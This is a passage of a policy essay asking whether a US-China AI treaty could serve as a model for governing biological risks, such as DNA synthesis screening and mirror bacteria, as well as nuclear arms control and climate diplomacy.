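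The most useful evidence for separating an AI treaty's own effect from that of a thaw in relations would be a treaty signed while relations were still bad. Such a treaty is conceivable. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion article, describes the two governments as worried about the same few AI catastrophes even as they fight over chips and trade. If they signed an AI treaty and then a biosecurity agreement without relations improving, a thaw would be a poor explanation for the second agreement, though a shared fear of catastrophe might still have caused both.

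Researchers could also compare later cooperation across fields. A general improvement in relations should help with almost everything, including fishing rights and student visas, whereas the AI treaty's own influence should be greatest where negotiators use its staff, channels or inspectors. Agreements that passed or failed by a few votes in a legislature, for purely domestic reasons, would be informative too. If later cooperation were just as common after the failures, the agreements themselves probably did little. Too few arms treaties have been decided this way to support a statistical test, so historians would have to rely mostly on private records of what officials wanted before the first treaty and what changed their minds.

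The study by Kinne and Peinhardt partly rules out good relations between governments as the explanation. It controls for trade, alliances and similar voting at the United Nations, though these are crude measures of how well two governments get on. It also found that defence agreements made investment treaties less likely, when good relations alone should have made them more likely. Good relations could still account for some of the 95 percent.

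### How an AI treaty could get in the way

The most mundane risk is that an AI treaty would take up the time of officials needed for other agreements. Negotiating and running a treaty like the draft by Scher and colleagues would occupy senior officials in both capitals for years. The American agency of the 1960s handled several negotiations at once, which suggests that governments can hire enough staff, but the time of presidents and senators is harder to expand. The comprehensive test ban that the agency was already working on in 1968 was not ready for signature until 1996, although disputes over verification might have delayed it anyway.

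Intrusive inspection could also provoke a backlash. Companies that resented having inspectors in their data centres would have good reason to fight similar rules for biotechnology, where American officials were already worried about commercial secrets in 2001. Defenders of inspection can answer that the superpowers started gently. SALT I involved no visits, and American and Soviet inspectors entered each other's missile sites only in 1988. A few years without leaks from data centres might reassure drug companies too. But the draft rejects a gentle start on the grounds that the danger is too urgent, so a backlash against its design seems quite likely.

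Other countries may resent a bargain between two powers. Hatz reports this criticism of proposals for a "club" of advanced states, and it would also apply to a treaty that gave Washington and Beijing vetoes and reserved chips for members. The resentment could spread to talks on carbon or pandemics, which need India, Brazil and many others. The best counterexample is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which openly favours five nuclear powers but has been joined by nearly every state, partly because it promises help with civilian nuclear energy. Some proposals Hatz reviews would similarly pair limits on AI with a share of its benefits. That would probably reduce the resentment but not remove it, since many members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty still complain that the nuclear powers have not disarmed.

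Governments could also learn the wrong lesson, as climate negotiators did from the ozone treaty. They might conclude that two powers can settle any global problem on their own, or that no agreement is possible until there is a frightening accident. Hatz would answer that discovering why a design won't work in a new field is useful. That is a good answer for researchers, who have time to make the comparison, but politicians tend to cite a precedent briefly without examining whether it fits.

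A collapse would be more damaging, and it is a realistic worry because the drafters fear the agreement would be short-lived. The most hopeful case is the pause in nuclear testing that began in 1958. *Working with the Adversary* (2023), from the American research organisation CNA, describes how the pause held for nearly three years while doubts about verification and domestic pressure to resume testing hampered talks on a permanent ban. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961. Less than two years later, the same governments signed a test ban that left out underground tests, which were the hardest to detect from a distance.

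The Cuban missile crisis came between the failed pause and the treaty, so the pause alone can't explain the treaty. Everyone also knew who had ended the pause by resuming testing, and when. Discovering a secret AI project would probably do more harm to later talks, because it would discredit the inspectors as well as the government that had deceived them.

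## What could carry over to biological risks

None of the main arrangements against biological dangers gives international inspectors a right to enter a laboratory. In 2022, two decades after the inspection protocol failed, members of the Biological Weapons Convention set up a working group to strengthen the convention. CBW Events' *The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025) lists compliance and verification as one of the group's seven topics. Delegates held the second-to-last session in August 2026, much of it in small closed meetings, and agreed on some passages of a draft report. A week later, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026), the draft was in its seventh revision and the group had until December to finish. The report would only recommend measures, which members would still have to adopt or negotiate.

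Members of the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted a newer treaty, the Pandemic Agreement, which WHO describes as legally binding, on May 20, 2025. They postponed the hardest part, an annex under which countries would quickly share samples and genetic data from dangerous pathogens and get access to the resulting vaccines, tests and treatments. The agreement cannot open for signature without it. Hindustan Times' *WHO’s pandemic pact paralysed over pathogen sharing* reports that rich countries want fast and sometimes anonymous sharing, and have resisted making companies sign enforceable contracts with the WHO. Poorer countries fear that they would hand over the data and then wait for the vaccines. Nine rounds of talks since July 2025 have not settled this, according to News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen*, and negotiators now aim to finish by May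 2027.

The agreement mostly covers preparing for and responding to outbreaks. Rules on who may create a dangerous pathogen come mainly from national governments, and those rules changed a good deal in 2026. On July 20, the United States barred federal funding for several kinds of risky experiments. On November 5, it tightened its rules on synthetic DNA, which researchers order online or make on a benchtop machine.

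Under the November policy, anyone with federal life sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop machines from certified suppliers. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that these suppliers must verify their customers, keep records for at least eight years, and check every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of the genetic code) for sequences linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. Violators can lose their funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027. It does not cover privately funded laboratories, though bills before Congress would. Britain is considering its own screening law, according to The Straits Times' *Britain plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons*.

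### Chips and synthetic DNA

Synthetic DNA is the closest biological equivalent to the advanced chips that the draft AI treaty by Scher and colleagues depends on. A computer can design a pathogen, but someone still has to make its DNA. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* calls DNA synthesis companies one of the few chokepoints between digital knowledge and actual capability.

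A register of DNA would be useless, though, because a laboratory that has a piece of DNA can copy it cheaply. A treaty would have to require checks on DNA orders before delivery, rather than counts of stocks afterwards. This is closer to the customer checks that the Conditional AI Safety Treaty requires of companies renting out computing power.

Benchtop DNA machines could be registered much as chips would be. The November policy already goes further by requiring new machines to refuse any job that a verified screening program has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. The AI treaty's drafters are still waiting for chips that can securely report on their own use. If the rule for DNA machines works, AI negotiators may learn more from it than biologists would from an AI treaty.

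The rule still has large gaps. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by *Science*, quotes Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University, who points out that the rule applies only to new machines. The policy encourages but doesn't require manufacturers to buy back or exchange the many already in use. She adds that there are many ways to alter DNA without synthesising it from scratch. Kevin Esvelt of MIT worries that an attacker could order many pieces shorter than 50 nucleotides from different suppliers and join them together.

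Small laboratories pose a more basic problem. The AI draft can ignore anyone with fewer than 16 top chips, because a banned training run on so few would take years, but a biosecurity treaty could not safely ignore even the smallest laboratory. American authorities have found unlicensed laboratories only by accident, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology*.

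The supply of synthetic DNA is also much less concentrated. China has about 34 percent of the world's DNA synthesis providers, by ChinaTalk's count, and a customer turned away by one company can try another. Jason Gammack, who runs a synthetic DNA company, writes in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that screening costs money and delays orders, and that a competitor who skips it may win the sale.

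A biological version of the AI draft's members-only rule for chips would let suppliers sell machines and DNA only to countries that require screening, and let members buy only from those countries. Even without a treaty, foreign suppliers may adopt screening to keep access to the American market, as Hopkins (2026) notes in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*. But a supplier that sells only to private customers elsewhere would not have this reason to screen, and an attacker would look for such a supplier.

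The value of partial coverage depends on what the attacker knows. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out the 2030 goals of Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity projects. Sentinel Bio wants more than 80 percent of companies to screen both orders and customers, and 90 percent of providers to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If the second figure applies to the companies that screen, a buyer who ordered a dangerous sequence from a random company would have about a 72 percent chance of having it recognised (0.8 × 0.9). A buyer who knew which companies don't screen would face almost no risk of this.

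Monrad and colleagues therefore also want policies and disclosures to leave attackers uncertain about which companies might let a dangerous order through. This is awkward for a treaty because its members usually want to see who is complying. Inspectors would have to tell governments which companies are weak without letting the names leak.

Inspectors could test screening without site visits, which is a big advantage over most biological controls. They could place disguised orders for dangerous sequences and see which companies filled them. America's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is to run broadly similar tests on suppliers. Test orders would avoid much of the dispute over commercial secrets that helped to defeat the 2001 protocol, but they would not detect a government making DNA for its own weapons programme.

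ChinaTalk proposes that Washington and Beijing discuss screening in their AI talks because it is narrow, relatively easy to verify and places little burden on AI developers. That seems right, and it is a problem for the claim that an AI treaty could serve as a template. A deal on screening would be much easier to reach than a treaty halting the most advanced AI, so there is no good reason to wait for the treaty.

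### Compute thresholds and lists of dangers

A compute threshold has no direct biological equivalent. The 50-nucleotide minimum is only superficially similar, because a longer order isn't more dangerous in the way that a larger training run tends to produce a more capable model. Regulators instead list dangerous sequences or experiments.

Lists of sequences are becoming less reliable. Most screening programs compare a DNA order with databases of known pathogens and toxins. Gammack warns that AI can redesign a sequence so that it looks unfamiliar but keeps its dangerous function, or help someone divide it into parts that look harmless separately. The obvious response is to screen for what a sequence does, which is harder. An American standard due on October 13 would have required this, but eleven days beforehand *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram, 2026) found that the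 government had not issued the promised guidance. The November policy has since replaced the framework companies were following, and NIST will maintain the list and the method for deciding what belongs on it.

The AI draft's procedure for emergency changes to thresholds would suit a list of dangerous sequences. A biological agency could use it to add a newly discovered danger immediately, subject to later approval, but it would have to decide how much to publish. People can't learn how to build a dangerous model from a compute threshold, but an attacker might learn what to try from a new entry on the list. If the agency kept some entries secret, members would have to enforce rules they could not fully explain to their own scientists.

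Lists of experiments have a different weakness, because biologists often can't predict what an experiment will produce, whereas an AI developer can calculate the size of a training run before starting it. The policy that the United States Government (2026) adopted in July lists seven outcomes, among them making a pathogen spread more easily, helping it resist treatment and recreating an extinct one. It bars funding for work that could seriously harm society and that "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" any of these outcomes. An independent body reviews doubtful proposals, normally within 90 days, and may audit up to a quarter of the proposals that researchers declared harmless each year.

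Scientists have already disagreed about where this line falls. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long argued for stricter oversight, said the policy could be too loose or too strict in practice, according to an article on the Chinese site Huxiu. The article also says that officials suspended 40 projects in 2025 as possible violations, and that about half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. An international version would lead to more such disagreements, because scientists and officials in every member country would have to interpret the same vague wording the same way.

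### Reporting incidents, outbreaks and accidents

Political leaders who want more control of AI have asked governments to share reports of serious incidents. A reporting clause in an AI treaty would add little to the rules for biological risks, because the International Health Regulations have for years required states to notify the WHO within 24 hours of assessing that an event may be an international health emergency.

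When governments don't report an outbreak, it is usually because reporting would harm them. South Africa reported the Omicron variant of the coronavirus in November 2021, and other countries banned travel from it within days. Sharing a pathogen can also put a country at a disadvantage, because companies elsewhere can use it to make a profitable vaccine. This is part of the reason for the deadlock over the Pandemic Agreement. AI incident reports seldom have that kind of value, so negotiators who copied an AI reporting rule would have to add an agreement on sharing benefits, which they have so far failed to reach.

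Laboratory accidents are a more promising use. The July policy requires researchers to report federally funded work within 24 hours if it unexpectedly meets the policy's definition of dangerous research, but that duty does not cover a spill or an infected technician. A history of laboratory leaks in the BMJ, summarised in Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*, describes them as "not uncommon". If AI companies had got used to reporting near misses to an international agency, its methods for protecting confidential details might be worth copying. But only a few companies develop the most advanced AI models, while thousands of laboratories handle pathogens, and many would fear that an honest report would get them closed.

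Governments could also share reports of refused DNA orders. Under the November policy, American screening programs must report flagged orders to federal authorities such as the FBI. If other countries received these reports, a customer turned away by an American company would find it harder to buy the same sequence abroad. The United States and China would have to exchange the names of suspicious customers, some of whom might work for one of the two governments. Their experience of exchanging sensitive reports under an AI treaty would help more than any of the treaty's wording.

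### Mirror life, the most favourable case

The draft AI treaty restricts a wide field of research, which its drafters consider one of its weak points. A ban on creating mirror bacteria would be much narrower. Many of the molecules in living things can take two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, and life on Earth uses almost entirely one form of each. Mirror bacteria would be made of the opposite forms. They don't exist, and in December 2024, 38 scientists, including several who had previously hoped to create them, warned that nobody should.

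The fear is that immune systems would not properly recognise mirror bacteria, and that the viruses and microbes that keep ordinary bacteria in check could not attack them. Mirror bacteria might then spread through people, animals, crops and wild ecosystems, with no way to reverse the spread. In *Prevention Beats Nonproliferation*, Cuéllar, Hinderstein and Relman (2025) compare the timing favourably with the start of the nuclear age, when diplomats began work only after the bomb existed. The table applies the seven conditions from the earlier checklist, and its scores are again judgments.

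| Condition | Mirror bacteria |
|---|---|
| Chokepoint | Mixed: mirror-image ingredients are unusual enough to watch, but chemists also buy them for harmless work |
| Decisive actors | Good for now: the work would take rare skills and a great deal of money |
| Detectability | Mixed: a large project would attract attention, but there are few reliable warning signs |
| Cost of restraint | Good: the bacteria have little known use |
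| Substitutes | Good: chemists can already make mirror molecules without them |
| Harm to the violator | Good if the warnings are right: the maker's own country would have no protection |
| Speed of technical change | Mixed: the first one is probably at least ten years away, but AI could shorten that |

These scores are better than AI's, and much better than those for engineered pandemics in general. Cuéllar and colleagues cite estimates that creating mirror bacteria may take more than ten years, though a concerted effort costing $500 million to $1 billion might speed it up. A terrorist group could not do that today. In the participation model, a state that believes the warnings gains by holding back even if no other state does, because it gives up almost nothing and avoids causing a disaster itself.

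Several parts of an AI treaty could be useful for governing mirror bacteria. Its expert body could be a model for one that decides which experiments come too close to creating a mirror cell. Its restrictions are meant to last until researchers can show that advanced AI is safe, and a ban on mirror bacteria could have a similar condition. Supply controls would also transfer, but would cover mirror-image building blocks instead of chips. Inspectors would not need anything like the draft AI treaty's constant monitoring of data centres, at least while building a mirror cell still takes a large and expensive team.

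Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, give a strong reason to act early. The first successful experiment might also make containment impossible, so governments could not wait for an accident before tightening the rules. Their strategy, published by the research organisation RAND, starts with China. They warn that an agreement only among American allies could provoke the competition it was meant to prevent, and they want the United States to renounce mirror life even if it suspects that others are pursuing it. That last recommendation makes sense only for a danger of this kind. Few officials would accept it for AI, where the side that holds back might lose a great deal.

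Governments have done little so far. A footnote in the July policy lists creating mirror organisms among the outcomes that federal money may not support, but this restriction does not bind private funders. No government had passed a law against the research as of September, according to the article on Huxiu.

### Where to draw the line on mirror biology

The main practical objection to a ban is that mirror molecules are useful. They could make longer-lasting drugs because the body breaks them down slowly and the immune system tends to ignore them, as The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* explains. Almost nobody proposes to ban the molecules, but it is harder to decide whether to restrict tools that would help make both the drugs and mirror bacteria.

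The best-known example is a mirror ribosome. Ribosomes are the parts of a cell that build proteins. A mirror version could make long mirror proteins that are hard to produce by ordinary chemistry, but it would also be a direct step towards a mirror cell. Cuéllar and colleagues admit that the red lines are not yet clear and that some scientists have an interest in keeping their own work permitted. A treaty that banned only the finished bacterium would let laboratories legally do nearly all the preparatory work, after which the last step might be easy. Banning mirror ribosomes as well would deprive some researchers of a valuable tool because of a danger that is still theoretical.

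Scientists also remain unsure how dangerous mirror bacteria would be. British government advisers noted that a mirror structure might help a bacterium evade immunity but also make it harder for it to infect ordinary cells, according to a Russian-language article on kz24.news. Mirror bacteria would also find fewer nutrients they could use. These doubts don't justify running the experiment, given how little anyone would gain from it, but they matter for compliance because the harm a violator would suffer deters only people who believe in it. Kalra and colleagues expect that some people may try to create mirror life because they reject the warnings, think they can control the risk or want a weapon.

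Uncertainty about where the danger begins is less harmful for mirror life than for AI, because governments have less reason to go near that point. Apart from a few tools such as a mirror ribosome, the steps towards a mirror cell bring very little benefit, so a treaty could ban work well short of the danger with little loss. That advantage will shrink if the methods become cheap enough for a small laboratory, and a ban would then face the same problems as any other biological control.

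Mirror life is therefore the best biological candidate for a treaty, but it does little to show that an AI treaty is needed first. States have previously banned things in Antarctica and in orbit before anyone had deployed them there. Kalra and colleagues also want governments to start on treaties and legislation now because both take so long. A ban on mirror bacteria could easily be finished before an AI treaty, and AI negotiators might then borrow clauses from it.

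### What an AI treaty would cover directly

An AI treaty could reduce biological risk even if it had no influence on how biology is governed, because AI models can help people do biological work. In April the New York Times reported that chatbots had told scientists how to obtain genetic material, turn it into a weapon and release it in public, according to The Straits Times' report on the British plans. It is less certain how much such advice helps beginners. SecureBio and RAND examined transcripts from a 2025 laboratory study in which chatbots had not made novices more successful, and found that the models often gave wrong advice. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the result is only weak evidence that current ones would not help novices.

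An AI treaty would best cover the biological risk from the next generation of general-purpose models. The draft by Scher and colleagues would stop developers from training them, and the Conditional AI Safety Treaty would pause a model if testers found it gave dangerous help. Neither would do much about models that people have already downloaded. ChinaTalk notes that Chinese developers publish more of their models openly, which makes safeguards inside the models harder to enforce.

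*Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development and Use* (Dettman, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes specialised biological design tools from general-purpose AI. Many of these tools take far less computing power to train than a leading chatbot, so a compute ceiling would miss them, and the AI draft deliberately leaves narrow scientific and medical applications legal. The American policy of July also permits purely computational research unless it involves a country or institution on a list of concern. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that a group of officials will monitor developments in other computational work. To cover design tools, AI negotiators would have to add a lower threshold for models trained on biological data, or a rule about what such models can do.

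An AI treaty would not directly affect a natural outbreak or a government laboratory whose staff already know how to make a weapon. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) describes RAND's nine measures against AI-enabled attacks, which extend well beyond controls on AI models. They include restricting access to materials and preparing public health services well enough that an attack would seem less worthwhile.

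This direct protection is easy to confuse with the treaty's value as a template. If fewer people tried to make pathogens after an AI treaty took effect, the reason might be that they had worse advice, so the decline wouldn't show that chip inspection suits biology. The protection could also delay a biological agreement if governments believed they had already dealt with the problem, and it would last only as long as the AI limits. A screening agreement modelled partly on the AI treaty could stay in force after that treaty collapsed, when it would have more dangerous designs to catch.

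## What could carry over to nuclear weapons and climate change

Governments have negotiated over nuclear weapons for eighty years and over the climate for more than thirty. Both fields already have treaties, expert staff and ways of monitoring states, so an AI treaty would have to offer something they lack. In 2026, neither field had an agreement among the largest powers to limit themselves.

### Nuclear arms control in late 2026

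New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired on February 5. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026), the treaty had limited each country to 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 missiles and bombers. Inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed. Russian President Vladimir Putin offered to respect the limits for another year, but Trump did not accept. The two largest arsenals therefore have no binding limits for the first time in more than half a century.

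Trump wants any new treaty to include China. According to Pentagon figures in WFTV's *China's nuclear buildup is 'hot and heavy,' Trump says*, China's stockpile was in the low 600s through 2024 and is on course to pass 1,000 warheads by 2030. China has traditionally replied that the United States and Russia must make deep cuts first. In April, its disarmament chief, Sun Xiaobo, called an American proposal for talks among several nuclear powers an attempt to shift responsibility onto others, and said China was not interested.

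Sun was speaking at the Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference, which is held about every five years. The conference ended in May without an agreed document, for the third time in a row. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, trace the deadlock largely to a sentence saying that Iran could never have nuclear weapons. The United States insisted on the sentence, but Iran rejected it and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities. The five recognised nuclear powers cooperated only in removing specific disarmament commitments from the draft. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) also blames their unwillingness to talk seriously about disarmament.

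The position shifted slightly on November 19, when Xi, Putin and Trump met in Shenzhen and announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that their statement contained no steps towards limits, but that Xi did not repeat the demand for deep cuts first. The demand may have survived in private, since Trump said that when he asks China to stop building, it asks whether he will give up 2,000 weapons. The Association's editorial *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) points out that the same three countries have held a formal nuclear dialogue with Britain and France since 2010, without tangible results on arms control.

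### Nuclear ideas returning to their source

Nuclear negotiators would learn little about drafting from an AI treaty. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), an early proposal, already drew on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The longer draft by Scher and colleagues borrows from nuclear arms control throughout, and the table gives further examples.

| In the draft AI treaty | Nuclear source | What the drafters changed |
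|---|---|---|
| A register of where large chip clusters are | START I's exchange of coordinates and site diagrams for long-range weapons | Many of the sites belong to companies |
| Keeping AI chips apart from other computers | START I's ban on keeping long-range missiles at space-launch sites | They would tolerate exceptions |
| Monitoring data centres from outside | Inspectors who weighed and scanned vehicles leaving missile factories under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles | Inspectors would also go inside |
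| Tracking where AI researchers work | A centre set up in 1994 to keep former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful jobs | Officials from the rival country could interview researchers |

Nuclear negotiators in 2026 already had treaty text to work from. Washington and Moscow could revive New START by changing little more than its dates. Anything an AI treaty added would have to come from the experience of carrying it out. That experience would matter most in dealings with China, because the United States and Russia have inspected each other before.

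### Chinese acceptance of inspection

China lets international inspectors into its chemical plants, but it has never let American officials check a limit on its weapons. The draft AI treaty would put American and Chinese inspectors in each other's data centres. It would allow up to 20 challenge inspections a year in each country, with access within 24 hours of the Council's approval. After a few years, security officials on both sides would know how much such visits reveal, from experience that no earlier treaty has given the two countries.

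Willingness to accept inspections might not transfer easily from data centres to missiles, because secrecy protects missiles in a way that it doesn't protect data centres. Suppose an enemy that knew the location of every warhead could destroy 90 percent of them in a surprise attack. A country with 6,000 warheads, the limit under START I, would have 600 left to retaliate with. A country with 600 would have 60, and missile defences might stop many of those. China therefore has a reason beyond habit to conceal its arsenal, and uneventful inspections of data centres wouldn't remove that reason.

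Equal limits would also be harder to find for warheads. The AI draft sets a single training ceiling for everyone, and its drafters list the loss of the American lead among its drawbacks. No warhead limit would be as neutral. A ceiling of 1,550 would let China more than double its stockpile, a freeze would legally preserve the American and Russian lead, and equal percentage cuts would leave the ratios unchanged. The AI draft offers no solution to this problem. But if Washington had already given up a lead in AI, Beijing might more readily believe that an arms treaty was not just a way to keep China behind. This is probably the most plausible form the demonstration effect could take for nuclear weapons.

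### Checking warheads without learning their secrets

Past treaties mostly limited missiles, bombers and launchers, which are large and fairly easy to count. To limit warheads in storage, inspectors would have to confirm that an object in a container is a real warhead without learning how it works. Nuclear laboratories have worked for decades on devices called information barriers, which measure the radiation from an object and display only a pass or a fail. But neither side trusts a device the other has handled. The host fears that the device secretly records the design, and the inspectors fear that the host has rigged it to pass anything.

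AI inspectors would have the same trouble with monitoring equipment in a rival's data centre. Scher and colleagues want methods that reveal whether chips are training a forbidden model without exposing military secrets or users' data, and they think present hardware is too insecure for this. If American and Chinese engineers worked out how to build and examine a device that both sides trusted, warhead inspectors could use much of what the engineers learned, even after the AI treaty ended.

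Other AI verification methods, such as rerunning a sample of a computation, would be useless for warheads. The draft also allows lighter checks at military and intelligence data centres to make the treaty easier to accept, although its drafters worry that this could look unfair. All warheads are at sensitive sites, so if an AI treaty succeeded by using lighter checks at such sites, its inspectors would have much less relevant experience to pass on.

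### Incident channels

The US-China channel for AI incidents was still under development on November 12, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, thinks each government would first have to make its companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then need to agree on which incidents to share, and would probably need to assign technical staff to the job.

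Such a channel could directly help prevent a nuclear crisis. If an AI agent broke into a network connected to nuclear command, the other side might mistake it for the start of an attack. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution told VOA that news of such an incident should reach both leaders quickly. The leaders would also have to believe it. An AI channel could have an advantage over a nuclear hotline, which ideally goes unused for years. Staff who had exchanged dozens of accurate reports about minor break-ins would have some reason to trust each other about a serious one.

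Communication channels between the United States and China work only if their leaders decide to use them, and they might not. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart. Military communication may also improve without an AI treaty. In September, the two governments agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to CBS News.

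### Giving up future weapons and keeping old ones

Trump said in November that a country needs only about ten nuclear weapons, and then that deep cuts would be hard for him to make. Many leaders could say the same, because a government that dismantles warheads gives up protection that its generals and allies already rely on. Forgoing superintelligence only means giving up something the government has never had, whose value is unknown and which might destroy it. Ukraine's experience makes disarmament harder, because it gave up the Soviet warheads left on its territory in the 1990s in return for security assurances, and Russia later invaded.

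Cheating also brings a greater advantage as arsenals shrink. Fifty hidden warheads would add about 3 percent to a force of 1,550 but 50 percent to a force of 100, so inspectors would have to become more accurate with each round of cuts. The AI draft initially avoids this difficulty because it lets countries keep using their existing models and bans only the training of more dangerous ones.

The closest nuclear equivalent to an AI treaty is a freeze. The Arms Control Association's editorial proposes that the five recognised nuclear powers stop enlarging their forces, especially long-range missiles and bombers, and add no warheads to existing ones. Satellites could check much of the first commitment. China would have to accept having a smaller arsenal than the United States and Russia, at least for a time, so a freeze would probably need a promise of later American and Russian cuts.

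States have given up weapons they already had. By Scher and colleagues' count, START I required the United States and the Soviet Union to phase out more than 4,000 warheads each. But each could keep 6,000, so they were cutting a surplus, and the treaty is little evidence of whether either would give up its last few hundred.

An AI treaty could make governments less willing to give up their nuclear weapons. The draft allows members to bomb data centres as a last resort, and nuclear weapons are the best deterrent against such an attack. But the treaty could also have the opposite effect. Scher and colleagues warn that AI could create new capabilities that undermine nuclear deterrence and tempt states to strike first. If AI could find submarines or disable command systems, nuclear states would want more warheads to be sure that some survived. Halting progress towards such capabilities might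 do more for nuclear stability than copying any of the treaty's clauses into a nuclear agreement, though the benefit would last only as long as the halt.

### Human control of nuclear decisions

The United States and China have twice agreed that people should stay in charge of military decisions. In Lima in November 2024, Xi and President Joe Biden affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. BusinessLive's *Humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms, Biden and Xi agree* (2024) reports that both governments' summaries of the meeting included the point. The understanding that Bessent described after Shenzhen extends human control to all major military operations, but it commits the two sides to less because, as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes, no written statement from the talks mentioned it.

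Neither defines human control. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that the governments still have to decide which operations count as major and how much human involvement is enough. Giving an officer two minutes to approve a machine's recommendation would satisfy the wording. Checking compliance would mean letting a rival examine command systems, which are among a nuclear state's most closely guarded secrets. Chip inspections could not help much, because a program that recommends a launch might run on very few computers.

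The Lima statement was easy to make because neither government wanted a machine to control its arsenal. It is also a small test of whether agreement on AI leads to agreement on arms. American and Chinese officials had last held arms control talks in November 2023, and China declined to continue them because of American arms transfers to Taiwan. The statement did not revive those talks. The Shenzhen announcement came two years later, during a wider improvement in relations. A treaty with inspections would be a much stronger precedent than a sentence in a summit summary, but the only direct evidence so far is discouraging.

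### Climate diplomacy in late 2026

Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country sets its own emissions target, rather than negotiating limits with other governments as at Kyoto. Every five years it submits a new target, which is supposed to be more ambitious than the last. It must report its progress, but it is not obliged to meet the target. The common aim is to keep warming well below 2°C and to try to limit it to 1.5°C.

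Bob Ward of the London School of Economics said the national plans submitted for the 2025 UN climate conference in Brazil were still inconsistent with limiting warming to 1.5°C (quoted in Bardsley, 2025, *Final deal at Cop30 stops short of commitment*). *COP31 Ends Without Climate Agreement as Divisions Deepen Over Fossil Fuels* (Vasilopoulos) reports that the UN Environment Programme has warned that emissions and current policies put the world on course for 2.8°C of warming this century.

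The American withdrawal from the Paris Agreement took effect in January 2026, and the United States has now missed two annual conferences in a row. China has not taken over as leader. Hurley, Ainger and colleagues (2025) reported in *COP30 wrap* that, at the conference in Brazil, China concentrated on its trade interests and opposed any new obligation to phase out fossil fuels.

The 2026 climate conference, COP31, ended in Antalya, Turkey, on November 22 without an overall agreement, the first such failure since Copenhagen in 2009. The final draft set goals for electricity's share of energy use and for carbon capture but left out the move away from fossil fuels, according to Down To Earth's *COP31 ends with no major deal*. The European Union and several island states would not accept a text without it, while Russia and a group of 22 Arab countries led the opposition to including it. Delegates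 did agree on 36 narrower items, including guidance on carbon markets, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock*. Countries can still reach agreement on routine matters, but progress on fossil fuels, the main cause of climate change, has stopped.

### Starting with the largest states

An AI treaty that began with the United States and China and then added other countries might encourage climate negotiators to do the same. They would not have to start with consensus among nearly 200 governments, the rule that allowed either side to block the text in Antalya. But the two countries produce only about 40 percent of the world's greenhouse gases, so halving their emissions would cut the world total by about a fifth. In AI, nearly all of the most advanced work would stop if both countries stopped training more powerful systems, at least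 until somebody else caught up.

Climate diplomats have already used cooperation between the United States and China to build wider agreement. Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced their countries' targets together in November 2014, a year before the Paris conference, which helped persuade other countries to commit. The United States has since left the Paris Agreement. Donald Trump objects to what it would cost American industry, and better communication with Beijing would not lower that cost.

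A small group would also reopen the argument about fairness. In Antalya, the Saudi negotiator said that Arab countries had caused less than 2 percent of past emissions and that rich industrial countries should carry most of the burden. AI has no comparable history, because the countries that would have to stop are the ones that created the danger.

### Making membership pay

The draft AI treaty reserves advanced chips for members, which makes other countries less able to build dangerous AI. The nearest thing to a scarce supply in climate policy is clean technology, since China makes most of the world's solar panels and batteries. But withholding those from non-members would be self-defeating, because they would burn more coal.

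It would be more logical to control fossil fuels than emissions, because the fuels pass through a limited number of mines, wells, pipelines and ports, where officials could count them far more easily than they could measure emissions at millions of boilers and exhaust pipes. Campaigners have proposed a fossil fuel non-proliferation treaty, named after the nuclear one. The obstacle is that Russia and Saudi Arabia own much of the oil and gas supply, so negotiators would need their agreement, and neither would accept a call to phase fossil fuels out. By contrast, American companies and their allies dominate the market for AI chips, so a government that wanted an AI treaty would already hold much of what it needed to control.

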